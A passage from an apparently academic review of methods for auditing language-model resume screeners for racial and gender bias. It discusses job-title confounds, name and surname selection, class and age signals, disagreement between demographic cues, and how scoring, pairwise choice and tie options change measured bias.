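Another invented example shows what this can do. An occupation has two titles. Under title A, the screener gives White names 2 points more than Black names, and under title B it gives them 1 point less. Forty percent of workers use title A and the rest use title B, so the average name effect for the occupation is

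$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times (-1) = +0.2$$

An audit that uses only title A gives +2, ten times the true average, while one that uses only title B gives −1, which has the wrong sign. Both audits are internally valid, because the name does cause the measured difference on the resumes tested, but neither result is true of the whole occupation.

Testing both titles equally often would give +0.5, which is closer but still wrong. The correct answer depends on how many workers use each title. O*NET's file of reported titles lists only the occupation, the title and whether a career website shows that title, so researchers would have to get the counts from a large collection of real resumes.

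Averaging over many occupations reduces the problem, because unusually large name effects from some randomly drawn titles can offset unusually small ones from others. In the example, an equal draw between the two titles gives the name effect a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the effect varied that much in each of 232 independent, equally weighted occupations, the random choice of titles would add a standard error of about 0.1 point to the overall average. So one title per code is probably good enough for an average over the whole study, although it would still give rare titles too much weight.

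Keeping one job title per occupation is much less adequate for studying a single occupation or a small group of them. Protective service is among the job families in Nghiem and colleagues' most unstable results, and the mapping has only three titles for it: Firefighting Supervisor, Fire Inspector and Gambling Investigator. The five cohorts don't add more titles, because they all use the same ones.

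Cutoffs can create an interaction between name and job title even when the scores have none. Suppose that name A raises the score by 1 point and name B lowers it by 1. In the nursing example, a registered nurse then gets 81 or 79 and a staff nurse gets 75 or 73. With a cutoff of 74, the registered nurse goes forward under either name, while the staff nurse goes forward only under name A. An audit of decisions that used only "registered nurse" would find no bias, although the names change the score by the same amount for both titles.

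### Titles that mark gender

A few English job titles, such as salesman and waitress, indicate the worker's gender. Putting "Salesman" on every resume would keep the title constant but conflict with the gender of half the names. Nghiem and colleagues avoid this problem by using gender-neutral titles such as Retail Salesperson and Flight Attendant.

Neutral titles are much harder to find in languages with grammatical gender, where many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, translated English job titles into four such languages. Of the 104 titles they used as search terms, 99 had separate forms in German, 81 in Spanish, 75 in Portuguese and 60 in French. These counts are approximate because the researchers used Google Translate and corrected only the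 Spanish translations.

They then gave each form to five multilingual embedding models, which ranked a long list of other job titles by their similarity to it. To score agreement between the two rankings, they measured how much the top titles overlapped at every depth, from the first title down to the whole list, and averaged the results. A score of 1 means the masculine and feminine forms produced identical rankings. When the list contained masculine titles, scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, depending on the model and language.

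These figures are hard to interpret because an average over a long list can hide large changes at the top. Among the Spanish titles, one model's rankings differed most between *abogado* and *abogada*, the masculine and feminine words for lawyer. Two of the top 20 results for *abogado* contained a word for associate or assistant, while eight of the top 20 for *abogada* contained a word for associate, assistant or intern. This extreme case isn't typical, but the difference would matter a great deal to an applicant. The search terms included no names, so the ending of the title was enough to change which jobs came up.

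The model with the smallest average gender difference was also the worst at finding relevant jobs, so its consistent rankings are a weak reason to prefer it.

In such languages, a gender audit can't simply keep the title fixed. If everyone is an *abogado*, the women's resumes have a masculine title, which may affect how some screeners score them. If the title follows the name, the audit measures their combined effect. That is reasonable for estimating the total effect of appearing to be a woman, as long as the researchers describe the title as part of the demographic signal. To separate the two effects, they can combine masculine and feminine names with both forms of the title, giving four versions of each resume. Restricting the audit to titles with a single form would also work, but would leave out most occupations, and in German nearly all of them. A comparison of racial groups within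 one gender avoids the problem, because everyone can use the same form.

### Inflated titles

Two people with the same title may do quite different work, partly because of job title inflation, in which firms give impressive titles to routine jobs. *Promotion Signaling and Signal Jamming* (Chen, Waldman and Yin, 2026) presents an economic model of why firms do this. Workers value an impressive title for its own sake, so firms can please them cheaply by giving them one. Inflated titles also make real promotions harder for other firms to recognize. A rival that sees "manager" on a resume can't be sure that the applicant manages anyone, so it must pay for a thorough interview to find out, and it offers less money to people it might otherwise poach. The basic version of the model always has an equilibrium in which firms give the managerial title to every experienced worker in a routine job.

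This is a theoretical result and doesn't show how common title inflation is, but it gives a screener good reason to trust the listed duties more than the title. There is some evidence that language models can do this. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tested models on real resumes and on deliberately difficult synthetic ones, and reports that they could infer an applicant's seniority even when the resume overstated it. If a screener discounts a title that the duties don't support, the title's effect depends on the tasks listed below it, and the score model would need another interaction, between title and tasks.

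Title inflation can't bias a comparison within a matched group, but it could matter in real hiring. If employers gave inflated titles more often to men than to women doing the same work, a screener that relied on titles would rate the men higher, even with the names deleted.

### The vacancy's own title

Vacancies also have titles, which Nghiem and colleagues didn't standardize beyond removing characters other than letters. Their published examples include Senior Applied Scientist, Court Reporter III and an endowed chair in agricultural sciences. The study pairs all eight names with the same three vacancies, so these titles can't become a confound. They also provide some of the variety that the resume titles lack. The design could in principle detect a name effect that appeared only for senior vacancies, but not one that appeared only for applicants with senior-sounding titles in the same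 occupation.

Vacancy titles can also determine which jobs enter an audit. Gao and colleagues selected 6,007 entry-level postings by searching titles for words such as "analyst," "associate," "coordinator" and "assistant." This is a practical way to filter a huge database, but the words mean different things in different industries. A sales associate in a shop usually has an entry-level job, while an associate at an investment bank usually ranks above an analyst. The filter can also miss entry-level jobs with inflated titles, such as a junior sales job advertised as "account manager." These errors affect which jobs the result applies to, but not the comparison within a pair.

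The wording of a job title may also signal gender. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites Damelang, Rückel and Stops, who analysed about a million job advertisements and found that titles and descriptions still differ along gender lines. An applicant's name might therefore have a different effect when the vacancy has a stereotypically masculine title than when it has a neutral title for the same work. Researchers could test this by changing only the vacancy's title.

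### Alternatives to a single title

A study could instead use several titles per occupation code and combine each with every name. Researchers could then estimate the name effect separately for each title, but the number of outputs grows quickly. Using three titles for the applicant's latest job would have raised Nghiem and colleagues' total from 982,656 outputs to about 2.9 million. Using three titles for every job in a four-job career would require 81 versions of the resume for each name.

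Researchers can avoid this drawback by drawing one title at random for each matched group. All the names on a resume still share a title, so the title term cancels out. Other resumes for the same occupation can have different titles. Nghiem and colleagues could have done this without extra outputs by drawing new titles for each cohort, as they did with tasks. A difference between cohorts might then come from either the titles or the tasks, but that seems acceptable in exchange for testing up to five titles per code.

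Drawing a title separately for each name is worse than drawing one title for the whole matched group. Separate draws remove the confound on average, but they add noise to the comparisons that a single shared draw does not. With two equally likely titles that differ by 6 points, as in the nursing example, the random titles give the difference between two versions a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. It would take about 1,800 pairs to bring the resulting standard error down to 0.1 point.

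| Design | Title confound | Title × name interaction | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One title per code | None within a matched group, or between resumes for one code | Hidden | The result may hold only for that title |
| Every title with every name | None | Visible for each title | Many more outputs |
| One draw per matched group | None within the group | Visible as variation between titles | Fewer resumes per title |
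| A separate draw for each name | None on average | Visible, but with more noise | Needs many more pairs |

When an audit uses several job titles, the analysis has to treat them as only a sample. Psychologists have long discussed this problem. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recounts that in 1973 Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test a few words and draw conclusions about language in general, without allowing for the chance that other words would have given different results. Judd, Westfall and Kenny made a similar argument about experimental stimuli in general in 2012. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies their argument to language models, warning that a single output may not represent what a prompt usually produces.

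The usual remedy is a mixed model, which treats some factors as fixed and others as random. In a name audit, name group would be a fixed effect, because the researchers want to compare those particular groups. Job title would be a random effect, because the titles stand in for others that the researchers could have used. The model must let both the average score and the name effect vary between titles (the latter is called a random slope). *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise advises researchers to add random slopes where the condition they are testing varies within an item.

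For equal numbers of resumes per title, the standard error of the average name effect is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the name effect between titles, $T$ is the number of titles, $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the remaining differences between pairs, and $N$ is the total number of pairs. To take invented values, let $\sigma_w$ be 1.5 points, $\sigma_e$ 5 points and $N$ 1,000. With one title, the standard error is 1.51 points. With five titles it falls to 0.69, and with ten to 0.50, without a single extra pair.

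An analyst who ignored the variation between titles would calculate a standard error of only 0.16 in all three cases. Adding more resumes under the same title would shrink that figure but barely change the real uncertainty about the occupation. With only one title, the analyst also can't estimate $\sigma_w$ from the data, so nothing in the results would show that the standard error is too small.

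With only two or three job titles, a random-effects model gives a very poor estimate of how much the name effect varies between titles. The model also assumes that the titles resemble a random sample of those in use, which isn't true if researchers pick the most realistic ones by hand. If an occupation has only ten common titles, it may be simpler to test all ten and weight them by how often workers use them.

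### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured name effects both with one title per occupation and with several, so it is unknown whether the interaction between title and name is large enough to matter. The numbers in the examples above only illustrate what could happen.

The closest evidence comes from Chen and Xiao, who rewrote resumes and found that the size of the effect depended on the kind of change. For Qwen2.5-7B, extra wording changed the outcome in 25 percent of the comparisons between candidates, turning bullet points into paragraphs did so in 38 percent, and simulated document extraction errors did so in 47 percent. A model this sensitive to layout could well be sensitive to job titles. But Chen and Xiao didn't vary titles or names, and a new title can change the seniority a resume implies, so their percentages don't apply to title changes.

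The missing experiment would be fairly small. Nghiem and colleagues have released their data and code, so other researchers could take 200 of their resumes and give the latest job five different titles from the same O*NET code. Eight names, three vacancies and two runs would produce 48,000 outputs per model, about a fifth of the original study's total for each model. Using one title per code would be a harmless simplification if the name effect hardly varied between titles. But if it varied by as much as the average name effect, results for individual occupations would need much wider margins of error.

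## Signalling race and gender with names and other cues

Within a matched group of resumes, researchers vary the name and keep the job title fixed, so the title's effect cancels out of the comparison. If a name also suggests the applicant's class or age, the screener's response to that suggestion becomes part of the measured effect.

### How a name list is made

Nghiem and colleagues used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. The list comes from an earlier study of hiring and salary recommendations, *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024). Most of the names come from a dataset based on the voter registration files of six Southern states. For each of 136,000 first names, the dataset estimates the share of people with that name who belong to each racial group. The researchers dropped names that appeared fewer than 200 times, then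 drew at random from those for which one racial group's share was at least 90 percent.

Too few Asian names and Hispanic male names met this standard, so the researchers took 10 of the 40 Hispanic male names and half of the 80 Asian names from a smaller dataset of mortgage records. The threshold for the added Asian names was only 80 percent, although the 2026 paper reports 90 percent for the whole list. The rule for gender was much weaker. A name counted as female if at least half of the people registered with it were female, so some names that clearly signal race may barely signal gender.

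*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) required each name to occur more than 1,000 times and more than half of its bearers to belong to one group. It then kept the 50 most distinctive names for each combination of race and gender. Fewer than 15 Asian names qualified, so the study left out Asian applicants.

These percentages also depend on where the records come from. Crabtree and Chykina (2018), in *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies*, show that the chance that someone with a given surname belongs to a particular race varies with the racial make-up of the area. The reason is Bayes' rule. With only two groups,

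$$P(\text{Black}\mid\text{name})=\frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{Black})\,P(\text{Black})}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{Black})\,P(\text{Black})+P(\text{name}\mid\text{White})\,P(\text{White})}$$

Suppose one in 1,000 Black people and one in 10,000 White people have a certain name. In a population where the two groups are equally large, 91 percent of the people with that name are Black. In one where White people outnumber Black people nine to one, 53 percent are. The name would pass the 90 percent test in the first population but fall far short in the second.

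A high threshold also excludes the names of many real applicants, such as Asian Americans whose first names are common among White Americans. The Asian names on the list are ones like Phuoc, Himanshu and Xuan, so the results may not apply to Asian Americans with names like Kevin.

### One surname per race

Nghiem and colleagues gave every White applicant the surname Schwartz, every Black applicant Washington, every Hispanic applicant Vazquez and every Asian applicant Yang. They used 2010 census data to choose common surnames with a strong racial association.

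The Asian first names include Rohit and Yoko, so the list can produce mismatched names such as Rohit Yang. Schwartz is a common surname among Jewish Americans, so a screener might respond to perceived religion as well as race.

The larger problem is that one surname per race makes the effect of race inseparable from the effect of the surname. Let the score be the sum of a race effect $\rho$, a first-name effect $\varphi$, a surname effect $\sigma$ and noise. Apart from noise, the average difference between racial groups A and B is

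$$\bar Y_A-\bar Y_B=(\rho_A-\rho_B)+(\bar\varphi_A-\bar\varphi_B)+(\sigma_A-\sigma_B).$$

With 40 first names per race and gender, the quirks of individual first names largely average out. But each race has only one surname, so running more resumes doesn't average out that surname's effect. If resumes with the surname Washington score below those with Schwartz, researchers can't tell from the data whether Jefferson would also score below Sullivan. Comparisons between men and women of the same race don't have this problem because both have the same surname.

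Suppose that the average score varies between surnames of the same race with a standard deviation of 0.5 points (an invented figure). If a study uses one surname for each of two races, its estimate of the racial gap then has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of surnames. With ten surnames per race, that standard error would be about 0.2 points.

Using a single surname for each race also weakens one of the study's conclusions. In seven of eight tests, swapping names of different races was more likely to cause an unusually large change in the written assessment than swapping names of the same race. A difference in the names' length had no effect. The researchers infer that the demographic contrast is responsible, rather than the surface form of the names. But a same-race swap changes only the first name, while a cross-race swap also changes the surname. A model that ignored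 race and responded more to two changed words than to one could produce the same pattern. Nghiem and colleagues invite others to repeat the work with different surnames.

Audits can limit the effect of particular surnames in at least two ways. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a test of model decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, used five surnames per race. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a housing audit, gave both of its racial groups surnames from the same list of ten, which included Baker and Hayes, so surnames can't cause a gap on average. Sharing surnames works less well for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because a surname like Baker would weaken the racial signal.

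### Class, foreignness, age and rarity

The best-known complication is that names also signal social class. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people what race they associated with various names. Names that highly educated Black mothers chose more often, such as Jalen and Nia, were less likely to be seen as Black than names that less educated Black mothers chose more often, such as DaShawn and Tanisha. A researcher who picks the names that people most reliably recognize as Black will therefore tend to pick names associated with less educated mothers.

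The 320-name list includes Jalen, Deshawn and Tanisha. Jalen was included because of who has the name in the records, which is not the same as how people perceive it. The mix of names can also differ between races. In the housing audit, 11 of the 18 first names in one pool were in the top quarter of their race for mothers' education, compared with none of the 14 in the other pool.

Morla and colleagues recruited ten volunteers to rate their 30 full names. The volunteers identified the intended race every time and the intended gender 97 percent of the time. They also judged Black applicants to be of lower social status in 56 percent of ratings, and White applicants in none. They took Hispanic applicants to be foreign-born in 95 percent of ratings, and the others in none. They found Black names less familiar (an average of 3.0 out of 5, against nearly 4.0 for the other two groups) but the easiest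 to pronounce. The sample was small and unrepresentative, though differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) uses name ratings from Elder and Hayes (2023) to argue that the ethnic cue in an experiment with Hispanic political candidates probably changed other impressions of the candidates as well.

A name can suggest class, but there is decent evidence that class usually doesn't drive the decision when humans are deciding. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that employers were inferring class from names. *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* (2017) reanalyzed an audit of legislators, using public records to measure what each name could signal about socioeconomic status and political resources. Neither signal predicted whether a legislator replied.

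*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) uses a large field experiment with 76 first names to test whether employers were responding to perceived class. Perceived class varies about as much among distinctive names within a race as it does between races, so employers who responded to class should have treated names of the same race and sex differently. The researchers found no significant differences of that kind (the smallest p-value was 0.24). However, each name had only about 1,100 applications, which gives its contact rate a standard error of roughly 1.3 percentage points. The whole racial gap was only 2.1 points, so the experiment could have missed small class effects.

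*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds using ten audit tools and ten models. The models favored the working-class candidates, one of the largest effects in the study. If a model associates a Black name with a working-class background, that association might raise the applicant's score and hide a penalty for race. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and a stated background is a much stronger cue than a name.

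One way to separate class from the trait of interest is to vary both. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) does this for gender and class by combining Spanish first names and surnames that suggest high or low status. However, it uses only one first name for each combination of gender and class, such as Agustina for a high-status woman and Byron for a low-status man. Any response specific to the name "Byron" therefore counts as an effect of class, just as any response specific to "Schwartz" counts as an effect of race.

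Names also suggest age. The White female list includes both Carole and Madison, and most American readers would guess that Carole is decades older. The resume's dates don't change with the name, so a young-sounding name may fit a long career badly. A random draw spreads such names over many resumes, but it doesn't guarantee that the racial groups have the same average apparent age. Researchers could check this by comparing the typical birth years for each group's names.

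A name's rarity matters because a model's training data contains far more about people called Susan than about people called Lazara. Nghiem and colleagues acknowledge that some disparities in their 2024 results could reflect how popular the names are in that data. Minimum counts of 200 or 1,000 remove the rarest names but don't make names equally common across groups.

Researchers can sometimes test such explanations by excluding particular names. In four of their hiring tests, Morla and colleagues found slightly lower scores for White men, whose names were also among the harder ones to pronounce. When they dropped everyone called Schroeder, because Geoffrey Schroeder was the hardest name, White men still scored lower in three of the four tests, and the gap grew in two. This is weak evidence against pronunciation as the cause.

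### How models read the names

A name signals race to a model only if the model associates the name with that race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a resume-screening audit, checked this by asking each model to infer the gender and ethnicity of every name, and all the models gave the intended answers. The four models that Morla and colleagues tested also identified race correctly every time, but they differed on class. One classified 93 percent of the Black names as lower-status, while another, Qwen, classified none of them that way. The same list of names can therefore signal class strongly to one model and not at all to another, which complicates any comparison between models.

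Asking a model directly about a name shows what it can infer, but it may not make that inference while doing another task. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) instead showed models a user's request for advice together with a racial cue, and let them answer "Black," "White" or "Unknown." The table gives the percentage of requests with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black."

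| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo-2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated race | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.1 |
| African American dialect | 14.5 | 9.7 | 0 |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2 | 8.6–35.6 | About 0 |
| Earlier conversations | Under 2 | Under 2 | Under 2 |

The rates for names are far below 100 percent, probably in part because these prompts had no surnames and "Unknown" is a sensible answer to a question about a stranger's race. Even so, a perfect score on a name quiz is poor evidence that the model detects race while reading a resume. If it often doesn't, an audit may find little bias simply because the signal is weak.

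### When different cues disagree

Tonneau and colleagues mainly tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They expanded 501 questions into about 14,400 requests for medical, salary and legal advice, such as what starting salary to ask for. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They added four kinds of cue: first names from three lists, the user's dialect (for race only), earlier conversations with real users, and a plain statement such as "User is a Black male." They tested the resulting 14.8 million prompts on three models.

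One study measured how much each cue changed each answer compared with no cue, then correlated those changes across cues. For the same racial group, the three name lists correlated at about 0.99. Names and stated race correlated at 0.84, while dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49 on average.

The agreement between name lists is weak evidence about bias, because the changes caused by Black names and White names also correlated at about 0.99. Most of a name's effect in this experiment seems to come from the presence of any name, so two lists could share that effect and still disagree about the small gap between races.

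The researchers therefore also compared the gaps themselves across the nine combinations of three tasks and three models. In eight of the nine, for both race and gender, at least two cues produced gaps in opposite directions with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Individual cues disagreed with the direction that most cues supported in the same combination in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender.

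Most of the disagreement came from dialect and earlier conversations, so these figures don't mean that a name audit gets the direction wrong a third of the time. Results from names rarely differed from the majority on race and never did on gender. But three of the seven sets of race cues were name lists, as were three of the six for gender, so names strongly influenced what the majority was. The majority result also isn't the correct answer, since both results can be true if models treat dialect and names differently. The study concerns advice to users, and the rates might be different for resumes.

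The cues differ in how they change the prompt as well as in how clearly they signal race. Dialect changes the grammar of the request, and earlier conversations make the prompt longer. The text's reading level predicted the model's answer in all nine combinations, while the race the model inferred predicted it in seven. OLMo-2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's, so it was apparently responding to the wording itself. Auditors who signal race through writing style could easily mistake such a response for racial bias.

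### Resumes without names

Employers can delete names, so some researchers test the details that remain. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study set in Singapore, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had a model write one neutral resume for each of 100 real job descriptions in 20 occupations. They then added a section of languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. A Malay applicant's resume might list the Malay language and volunteering at a mosque, while a male applicant's might list building computers. They made five versions of each neutral resume for each of the eight groups, which gave 4,000 resumes plus the 100 neutral ones.

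Models could easily tell the groups apart. Their F1 scores, which reach 1 when a model finds every member of a group and mislabels nobody, ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and from 0.91 to 0.98 for gender. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers removed the details in stages. Languages alone identified ethnicity with a score of about 0.97 but gave almost no information about gender. The gender score was 0.47 with languages alone and rose to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

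The added details also affected how 18 models judged resumes. In one test, the models chose between each resume and its neutral version. In another, they scored every resume separately, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. Chinese men ranked first overall in both tests. Indian applicants did worst in the first and Malay women in the second. The best and worst groups differed by about 6 to 7 percentage points on average.

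These gaps are harder to attribute to ethnicity or gender. A robotics club may suggest technical ability, which a screener could reasonably credit. Tan and colleagues reply that the ranking was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. They also ran a test with four models in which they changed only the stated language, and the Chinese version still won most often. This is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because an employer in Singapore might find Mandarin useful even though none of the vacancies required it.

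*Beyond the Name* points out that the staged removal always took out languages last, so it never tested whether the other details could reveal ethnicity without them. To find out, the researchers wrote 20 base resumes for four professional occupations in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. They then added prose about community work and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. For each background they wrote two explicit, two moderate and two faint texts. With one unmarked control, this gave 31 versions of each resume, or 620 in total.

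The overall recovery rate was 0.757, but it varied widely between the versions. With explicit cues, all nine models identified the background every time. With faint cues, the rate ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 across models. The lowest rate is below the 0.2 expected from random guessing among five backgrounds, so that model usually chose the wrong background or declined to answer. Deleting names and languages is therefore not enough to hide an applicant's background, but how much remains visible depends heavily on the model and on what the applicant writes.

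Recognizing a background also didn't lead the models to treat applicants noticeably differently. When the models scored the resumes, any shared difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. A large gap appeared only when models had to choose between two resumes, and it disappeared when they could call a tie. These results may differ from the Singapore results because of the details themselves or because of the measure, since counting top scores can turn a one-point difference into a lost place on the shortlist.

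### Can a name isolate race?

Some scholars object to the idea of changing race while holding everything else fixed. Sen and Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes ancestry, neighborhood and social class, among other things. On this view, a name swap changes only one element of race, and Sen and Wasow propose studying one element at a time. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) goes further and argues that "racial discrimination cannot be defined as the treatment effect of race." If the associated traits are part of what a racial category is, an experiment that makes them equal removes some of what it was meant to study.

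Leavitt illustrates the problem with a French hiring audit. To isolate religion, the researchers gave both applicants a Senegalese background and made one appear Muslim and the other Christian. Fewer employers responded positively to the Muslim applicant. But the French debate is mainly about Muslims with roots in North Africa and Christians with roots in Europe, and the experiment included neither group.

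Leavitt accepts that race may include these traits but denies that experiments must hold them equal. A study can target at least two different effects. Let $Y(g,v)$ be the average response to an applicant of group $g$ with other traits $v$, and let $p$ be the share of applicants with those traits. For groups 1 and 0,

$$\text{All else equal}=\sum_v p(v)\,[Y(1,v)-Y(0,v)]$$

$$\text{Within race}=\sum_v p(v\mid 1)\,Y(1,v)-\sum_v p(v\mid 0)\,Y(0,v)$$

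The first formula gives both groups the same mix of traits, while the second gives each group its own typical mix. In the invented example of the nurses' job titles, the screener ignored names but women more often had the higher-scoring title, so the all-else-equal effect of gender is zero and the effect that lets titles vary with gender is 2.4 points. Both are causal effects on the screener's scores.

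A study's conclusion can depend on whether it estimates the all-else-equal effect or the within-race effect. Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment that tested whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates and also varied the use of Spanish in campaigning. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, while the within-race effect showed a clear preference. A resume audit could report both effects if it combined every name with a range of schools, neighborhoods and activities and then weighted the results. The resumes used by Nghiem and colleagues contain none of these details, so they can only support an estimate of the all-else-equal effect.

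A simpler reply to the objection is that an audit measures the effect of the signal, which is well defined regardless of what race is. This effect includes any response to the class or foreignness the name implies, so Morla and colleagues describe their results as responses to everything the name suggests, not to race alone.

I find this reply convincing for the narrow claim that a screener treats Lakisha and Emily differently.

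A result based on names may not apply to Black applicants whose names don't suggest their race, since the screener never receives the signal. It also doesn't show whether the screener is responding to race or class. That matters to anyone trying to fix the screener, although an applicant called Lakisha loses the interview either way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that a racial cue works partly by changing impressions of class, so the class signal is part of the effect of race.

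## How the question put to the model changes the result

Two audits that use the same resumes and names can reach different results if one asks the model to score each candidate and the other asks it to choose between candidates. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites an example from an earlier audit by Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among job candidates but gave women lower salaries than equally qualified men when assessing candidates one at a time. However, one task was about hiring and the other about salary, so the format may not be the cause.

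### Scores and yes-or-no decisions

Scores can reveal smaller effects than decisions can, but models often use the scale coarsely. If a model gives a resume 4 out of 5, the score will usually stay at 4 even when a different name makes the resume look slightly better. The effect then appears only in an average over many resumes. An average difference of 0.05 points can mean that one resume in 20 moved by a whole point.

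A yes-or-no question detects a name effect only on resumes close to the model's cutoff, and a screener that accepts nearly everyone has few of those. In *Beyond the Name*, most of the nine models shortlisted every applicant, so their decisions couldn't differ by background. A simple logistic model gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

$$\text{gap} \approx \delta\,p(1-p)$$

$p$ is the share of applicants the screener accepts, and $\delta$ is the effect of the name on the log-odds of acceptance. The same $\delta$ produces a gap in acceptance rates about five times as large when the screener accepts half of the applicants as when it accepts 95 percent.

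A test can miss bias even when the acceptance rate is moderate. If seven of 12 resumes are clearly good enough and five clearly aren't, the screener accepts 58 percent, but no resume is close enough to the cutoff for the name to change the decision.

### Choosing between two candidates

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two resumes for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. The test covered 70 professions and used each pair of resumes twice, with the names swapped the second time. In 30,690 valid answers, the models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. Every model favored women by a statistically significant margin. When the models' results were combined, women were ahead in every profession, and the lead was significant in all but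 carpenter. The models tended to choose women more often in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48).

The models also scored the same resumes one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women again scored higher, but by only 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model showed a significant difference. Rozado argues that direct comparison reveals biases that separate scoring can miss. Another possible explanation is that a model with no real preference still has to pick someone, and the name is one of the few differences it can use to break the tie. Either way, an employer who asks a model to pick one of two similar finalists would get the larger effect.

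The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5 percent of the time, a 27-point gap between first and second place, compared with a gap of about 14 points between women and men. Twenty-one of the 22 models significantly favored the first candidate. Swapping the names keeps the order effect from distorting the gender result. But if the two effects simply add up, women would win only about 43 percent of the time in an audit that always listed the man first, and the models would appear to favor men.

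Even neutral labels can affect which candidate a model chooses. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3 percent of the time. The difference between men and women disappeared when each label went to both equally often. Adding pronouns such as "she/her" after a name also gave candidates a slight advantage, and they were chosen over those without pronouns 53 percent of the time.

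Older models showed order effects too. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the candidates in six orders. The researchers designed some of the prompts to give a particular candidate a 50 percent chance of being chosen, but the rate at which GPT-4 chose that candidate was often close to 0 or 100 percent, and it changed markedly with the order.

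A strong order effect may mean that the model has no preference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that averaging a model's choices over both orders improved predictions of its other choices. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, the average is 50–50, which correctly represents indifference. Averaging therefore makes an audit's comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't help a real applicant whose resume the employer submits only once, in second place.

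### Allowing a tie

*Beyond the Name* tested how the option to call a tie changes a model's choice between resumes. Nine models made 41,717 comparisons under prompts that forbade ties, encouraged them or did neither. When ties were forbidden, the models mostly picked the resume presented first, and minority applicants were selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants. In a choice between two people, that ratio would mean winning about 28 percent of the time. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called a tie in at least 94 percent of cases, and the gap between minority and Anglo applicants disappeared.

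*Beyond the Name* calls the 0.39 ratio spurious and attributes it to the order and content of the resumes. Order is an incomplete explanation, because the study presents pairs in both orders, which should cancel out any advantage of coming first. Content is more plausible, because the resumes signalled background through a section on community work and interests, and models forced to choose generally preferred a resume with such a section to one without it. They chose it 64.8 percent of the time when the section was culturally neutral, and 58.8 to 63.4 percent of the time when it suggested a particular background. The models may have been judging the activities rather than the applicant's ethnicity.

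So the ratio is poor evidence that the models rate minority applicants as less qualified. It is still a warning to an employer who forces a model to choose between applicants, because the losing applicant is rejected even if the model rates the two almost equally.

Allowing ties has its own drawback, which is that a model can call a tie despite a slight preference. The usual scoring also hides how often ties occur. Tan and colleagues counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averaged the results. If $w$ and $t$ are the shares of wins and ties, the win rate is

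$$W = w + \tfrac{1}{2}t$$

If a tie counts as half a win, a win rate of 53 percent could come from 53 wins and 47 losses, or from 6 wins, 94 ties and no losses. In the first case, the screener is choosing almost at random. In the second, it usually rates the candidates equal, but favors the same group whenever it doesn't. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would distinguish the two cases.

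### Does ranking reverse the bias?

In an audit of charitable aid rather than hiring, Lukk found that the direction of bias could change depending on whether models rated or ranked applicants. Fourteen models judged 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. When they rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic applicants 0.06 higher and Asian applicants 0.05 higher. When they ranked appeals side by side, Asian applicants placed 0.067 positions lower than White ones. Hispanic applicants placed 0.044 positions lower, which could be chance, and Black applicants showed no clear difference. These effects are small, since a drop of 0.067 positions is equivalent to losing one place once in about 15 rankings.

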